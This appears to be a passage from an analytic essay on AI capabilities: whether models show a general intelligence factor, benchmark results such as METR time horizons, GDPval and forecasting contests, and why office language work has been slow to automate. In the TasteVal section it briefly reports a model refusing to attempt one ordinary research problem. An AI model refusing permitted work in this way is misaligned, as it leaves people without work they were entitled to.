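Krakauer thinks that the general factor has weakened since developers began to build reasoning models and give them tools. He divided the models by release date and analyzed four tests in each period:

| Period | Number of models | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
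| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92 to 64 percent is large, but the 64 percent figure comes from only four models. With so few, the first factor would account for at least a third of the differences even if the scores were random, and Krakauer accepts that no statistical test is possible. When he used five tests, the share fell from 92 to 77 percent between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. This is better but still weak evidence that models were becoming more specialized.

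Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores and found that the remainders mostly correlated negatively across tests, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. However, the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. All five tests have nearly the same weight in the factor, so removing it is much like comparing each score with the model's own average. A model above its average on one test must be below it on another. For five tests that vary equally, the average correlation would be −0.25 even without any trade-off between abilities.

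### Human tests given to machines

Even a strong general factor among models need not be the same as human g. Ilić and Gignac expected their tests to form four groups familiar from research on people: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialized knowledge. Beyond the general factor, they found only one group, which combined reading with specialized knowledge. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models' scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. The comparison covered ten models at most, but the low correlation is striking because Raven's matrices predict so much about people.

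A model that solves a matrix problem has solved it, whatever the test was designed for. Reddy (2025) therefore goes too far in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* by calling it a category error to give models human intelligence tests. The objection is stronger against the further conclusions that psychologists draw from a score. A person who does well on Raven's matrices will probably also learn a new job quickly, but nobody has established that this is true of a model.

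Looking at demanding work itself tests the assumption more directly. Mathematics is an obvious case, but it might be exceptional because computers can check proofs.

### Choosing experiments

Deciding which experiment to run next is complex work in Gottfredson's sense, because there is no textbook answer and every result changes the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. To measure judgment rather than programming skill, the study had the models and experts describe experiments and interpret the results, while the same AI agent wrote and ran all the code.

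Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time a model needed to match the best human attempt at each problem. For example, a model that needs 20 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 40 is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much. It refused to attempt one of the problems, but excluding that problem from the whole comparison hardly changed the result.

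The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have therefore improved more at reaching a good result quickly than at finding a better one.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. Models do worse at judging research before anyone has tried it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent and the estimated agreement among researchers was 77 percent. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers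 published in 2026. The models often anticipated the broad direction of a field but fell far behind researchers on concrete approaches and on how likely their ideas were to succeed.

Neither study carried out the proposals to see whether they worked. Both compared the models' choices with researchers' choices, so a model with better judgment could lose points for disagreeing. Still, choosing an experiment and choosing a proposal probably demand similar amounts of g from people, yet the models beat experts at one and trailed them at the other. Quick feedback is a more plausible explanation of the difference than g.

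### Forecasting

Forecasting world events gives a clearer comparison because we can eventually check the forecasts against what happened. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that people who scored higher on reasoning tests, including Raven's matrices, made somewhat more accurate forecasts. Forecasting therefore depends on g to some extent, though knowledge and practice matter too.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, known as bots. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the professionals' lead changed as follows:

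| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The latest gap is so small that chance could easily explain it. But human professionals took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so most bots are much weaker than the best ten.

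*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was in first place on August 20 in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the final result. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with a company that makes a forecasting bot, so he has a stake in the question, but the contest results support his change of mind.

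Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that most forecasting bots consist of a leading language model and a program that guides it through a long research process. Part of their success may therefore be due to the people who designed that process. Even so, these systems now roughly match professionals at forecasting, which most people do badly.

### Easy for people, hard for machines

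The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier to get a computer to play checkers like an adult than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He thought that seeing and moving feel effortless because evolution has been improving them for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are still bad at it.

The boxes in Haznitrama and colleagues' test fit this pattern, as does the trouble some models have counting shapes in a grid. But networks now do very well at other tasks that are easy for most people, such as recognizing everyday objects and transcribing speech.

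Machine ability is also uneven within a single subject. Litt told Epoch AI that models were better than he was at proving inequalities, where they could explore examples by writing code, but much weaker in algebraic geometry. His view of how much mathematics models can do is now out of date, but his explanation for the unevenness may still hold. He said that each model is like one mathematician with particular strengths, and that we can learn little from a handful of similar models about what is hard for machines in general.

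Haznitrama and colleagues came closest to measuring whether the same things are hard for people and models. They compared how well people and each model did across the versions of their tests. The correlation with people was 0.72 for GPT-5 and 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, about as high as the correlation between one person and another. The correlation for the other eight models was near zero or negative.

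Studdiford and Lupyan's questions about everyday scenes gave the opposite result. A small model resembled people most, and stronger models resembled them less. The tests probably explain the difference. Weak models had trouble reading pictures, which people rarely find hard, whereas the everyday scenes were in text and misled people and small models in similar ways. How closely a model's difficulties resemble people's therefore depends a great deal on which tasks researchers choose.

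Difficulty for people is a better guide to difficulty for machines within one kind of task than across different kinds. The models in Ilić and Gignac's study averaged only 18 percent on multi-step school word problems. Later models solved those problems first, then Olympiad problems, and then research problems, the same order in which people find them difficult. But no one could have predicted from this order that models would prove famous theorems while some still struggled to keep track of twelve boxes in a picture. Predicting that would require knowing the form of the task, what the models have trained on and how quickly they can get feedback on their mistakes.

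## Why work done in language has been hard to automate

AI has not taken over customer service, translation or legal work on a large scale, even though language models train on text and much office work consists of reading and writing it. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, describes an international survey in which 78 percent of firms used AI, but executives reported almost no net effect on employment over the previous three years.

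Work done in language may have been hard to automate because models lack concepts. A model might write fluently about an insurance claim without understanding what a claim is, and its mistakes would make it useless to an insurer. But the delay could also come from errors that build up over many steps, knowledge that nobody wrote down, the cost of checking the work, or companies' habits. To choose between these explanations, we need to know how well models do this work and how quickly they are improving.

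### Facebook's assistant M

In August 2015 Facebook began testing M, a text-based assistant in its Messenger app. People could ask it in ordinary language to book an appointment, order flowers or deal with a company's customer service. M relied on a mix of AI and human staff, according to CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018). The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018) reports that a team of people answered the requests the software couldn't understand. Contractors worked on requests around the clock for more than two years and drew the pictures users asked for, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*.

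Facebook never offered this version to more than about 2,000 testers. In April 2017 it gave the general public a much simpler one, which followed conversations and suggested things such as stickers and polls. When a CNNMoney reporter and a friend were discussing a novel with bloodless corpses, M suggested they make dinner plans. Facebook closed the full service on January 19, 2018.

The dinner suggestion is weak evidence about current models, although it looks like a clear case of a missing concept. M was built before language models could follow a conversation, and today's chatbots would rarely make that mistake. M's costs are more relevant. ALPAC had found in 1966 that correcting machine translations cost more than translating from scratch. M had a similar problem, because each new user meant more work for the staff as long as people had to handle the difficult requests.

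### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and in most cases a program checks the result.
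3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the agent's 50 percent time horizon.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. This doesn't mean that it could work for that long. It means that GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person that long, and agents usually finish much faster than people. The horizon has grown quickly since then:

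| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The figures for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and Faisal reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and thought 40 hours was near the top of the plausible range.

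The individual time horizons are very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The trend is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent each time, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3.

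The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite right answer, unlike most office work, so its latest update added some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing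 evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

### Professional documents and freelance projects

OpenAI introduced a broader test, GDPval, in September 2025. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers and nurses, wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief. Other professionals then compared a model's document with one by a human expert, without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under 48 percent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71 percent for GPT-5.2 that December and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

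Each task behind these scores came with full instructions and the necessary files, and the model had to deliver only one finished document. It didn't have to find out what the client wanted or notice that a file was missing, so a score of 83 percent doesn't mean that a model could do 83 percent of a lawyer's job.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, gave a very different result. It tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. Graders judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work, and the best agent succeeded on only 2.5 percent of the projects. Many of the projects involved video, architecture or game design, so the low score is weaker evidence about work done in language than people often assume. In November 2026, the industry analyst Hinchcliffe wrote in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that AI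 was completing entire remote-work projects unassisted. That would be true whether an agent completed 5 percent of them or 50 percent, so we can't infer a success rate from it.

### What happens in real workplaces

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI program. The program suggested replies, but a person still handled every conversation. With its help, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Beginners gained the most, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

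Automation has gone further in translation than in other work done in language. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found in 2025 that employment of translators grew more slowly in parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more. A translator usually receives the whole text at the start and doesn't need to know much about the office it came from.

OpenAI has unusually detailed figures on its own researchers, who hand many tasks to AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

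| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the increase may be due to researchers choosing more suitable tasks. Even in October, agents failed more than half the time on tasks well within the horizons METR had measured.

Naam (2026) emphasizes this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimated the length of real tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time. Faisal gives his estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. A factor of more than 30 is too large to dismiss, although the comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because employees may give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, whereas METR mostly uses tasks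 that somebody has completed.

### How small errors add up

A long task can fail even if mistakes are rare. Suppose a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and a single mistake ruins the result. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For a second model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

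The way errors compound over many steps could explain both the delay and the recent gains. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent it has an even chance of completing 693. Making a tenth as many mistakes therefore lets it finish tasks ten times as long without any new concepts. Employers also need more than even odds, and tdo (2025) points out in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's horizon at 80 percent success was only 25 minutes.

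The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that every step carries the same risk whatever happened before. METR's data don't quite fit this assumption. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, GPT-5's 80 percent horizon would have been about 44 minutes. The measured horizon was shorter, so GPT-5 failed at short tasks more often than the simple model predicts.

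GPT-5 made six attempts at each task that takes people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded all six times on only one task in 64. Much of its failure therefore depended on the particular task, not just on chance. It may have lacked a skill or a piece of information, or applied a slightly wrong rule every time, as models may have done on many of Mondorf and colleagues' grid puzzles.

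Errors can also do less damage than the calculation implies, because a worker can notice a mistake and fix it. If a model with a 99 percent success rate per step caught and corrected nine out of ten of its errors, its effective rate would be 99.9 percent, and it would complete 100 steps about 90 percent of the time. Programmers can find such errors by running their code, but a lawyer can't run a program to check whether a letter has offended the client.

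### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can recognize a friend's face without being able to explain how. The economist David Autor later used this to explain why some jobs are hard to automate, because programmers can't write rules for a skill that nobody can describe. The builders of expert systems had faced the same difficulty.

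Learning from examples partly avoids this problem. The customer-support program learned from records of past conversations, including those of the best agents, and Brynjolfsson and his colleagues think it passed on some of these agents' unwritten skill to beginners. This would explain why the best agents gained so little.

A model can learn only from what somebody recorded. An office manager may know that one supplier always delivers late and that a director wants a phone call before any bad news, but neither fact may be written down. Forbus argues in *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective* that professions teach their principles explicitly but pass on the skill of applying them through apprenticeship and experience. A law student can memorize the definition of a tort, a wrong for which someone can sue, but it is harder to see which facts in a client's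 long story are relevant to it.

If unwritten knowledge is the main obstacle, models should do well on self-contained tasks and much worse on tasks from inside a company. The evidence shows this pattern. A two-hour task in METR's work is one that a new employee or outside contractor, rather than someone who already knows the project, could finish in two hours. The gap between METR's horizons and the figures from OpenAI and Google is in the expected direction.

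New employees start without this knowledge too, but they soon pick it up. Forbus notes that people can teach an assistant a routine office task without hundreds of examples. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it has to rely on notes or on whatever fits in its prompt. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this was the main reason he couldn't hand over even simple writing and editing to language models. Their first attempts were acceptable, but he had no good way to teach them his preferences over time.

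Better memory may solve part of this problem without any change to the weights. GPT-6 Astra did far better at the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its earlier reasoning as well as its notes, but a game is much shorter than a job. An employer could test whether learning on the job is what models lack by comparing a model with a new employee on the employee's first day and again after six months. If it is, the two should perform equally well at first, and the employee should be doing better by the second comparison.

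### The cost of checking

Even good work from a model saves little time if someone has to check it carefully. Suppose a lawyer needs 60 minutes to summarize a contract, while a model does it almost instantly and gets it right 80 percent of the time. If checking takes 20 minutes, and the lawyer redoes the summary whenever it is wrong, the average time is 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 minutes, which saves nearly half an hour. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 62 minutes, and the lawyer would be faster without the model. Raising the model's accuracy to 95 percent would only reduce that average to 53 minutes.

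In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools and found that 17 to 33 percent of their answers contained made-up information. Those tools are now out of date, but a lawyer who relies on a citation still has to read the case.

When work is hard to check, training models to do it is slower, and so is using them. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. We would therefore expect models to improve fastest at work that is easy to check, whether or not it is complex enough to demand high g from people. METR's results on programming and evaluation design fit this expectation well.

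### Concepts and reliability in statistics exams

*Beyond Accuracy* (McGee, Smith and Cabrera, 2026) used statistics exam questions to try to determine whether language models lack concepts or use them unreliably. The study gave 15 models 90 questions, ranging from high school to doctoral level. On the 73 multiple-choice questions, the models scored between 55 and 78 percent.

McGee and her colleagues then ran the models' written explanations through a program that sorts text into topics by finding words that tend to occur together. It found 20 topics, such as hypothesis testing and the interpretation of histograms. Each topic took up a similar share of every model's explanations, and there was no evidence that the shares differed between right and wrong answers. The researchers conclude that the models differ much more in how reliably they apply statistical concepts than in which ones they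 invoke.

This counts against the idea that weaker models fail because they think of the wrong part of statistics. But every model answered the same questions, and a question about a histogram will lead almost any model to write about histograms. A student can also use the term "confidence interval" correctly in one sentence and misunderstand it in the next. The study therefore shows that the models used the right vocabulary, but not that they understood the concepts.

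The scores are also an imperfect measure of reliability. Each model answered each question only once, so a one-off mistake looks the same as a consistent misunderstanding. Seven of the high school questions required results from earlier questions that the models never received.

The models also differed in how often they reached no conclusion. Grok 4.3 had the highest score and gave a definite answer to every multiple-choice question, but 22 percent of its answers were wrong. GPT-5 scored only 67 percent because it often reached no conclusion, but 87 percent of the answers it did give were right. An employer who can't check every answer might well prefer GPT-5, because an open question is easier to deal with than an unnoticed mistake.

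### Slow organizations

Companies may also be slow to use what models can already do, because they have to reorganize work, protect confidential data and decide who is responsible for mistakes. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 32 percent of respondents to a McKinsey survey had expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the next survey, only 14 percent said it had. The executives in Orrell's account estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three years.

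Employment figures can also miss changes that have already begun. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), AI's effects may be showing up as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment. A company can automate some of its work without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave.

Slow organizations can't be the whole explanation, because the same gap exists at fast-moving companies. In October, OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing daily. They had strong reasons to make the agents succeed, but the agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

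### Which explanations fit the gains as well as the delay

All of these explanations fit the delay, but the recent gains help tell them apart. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, though the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The models behind these gains are still neural networks trained by gradient descent. If such models lacked concepts altogether and needed a breakthrough to get them, their performance on real work should have stayed low.

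Unreliability is the explanation that best fits the gains, since small improvements in reliability at each step make much longer tasks possible. It doesn't explain why a model fails some tasks every time, or why it does so much worse inside a company than on a benchmark. Unwritten knowledge and the inability to learn on the job explain those failures better, and the difficulty of checking work explains why progress has been fastest where a computer can do the checking. Organizations also change slowly, which accounts for much of the remaining gap between what models can do and how many people companies employ.

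A weaker version of the concepts explanation is still plausible. Models may have most ordinary concepts but lack some that expert judgment depends on, such as a sense of which question is worth asking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents carrying out well-defined research tasks while people set the priorities and judge the results. The evaluations that METR's staff rejected are probably the best evidence for this view, because a model can read almost everything published about designing evaluations. But METR tried only a few tasks of this kind, and its staff may have wanted things they never wrote down.

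Employers could test whether a model lacks information or a concept by taking tasks it always fails and giving it, in detail, everything an experienced colleague would know about them. If the model then succeeds, it was missing information. If it still fails, but a new employee given the same information succeeds, a missing concept becomes much more plausible.
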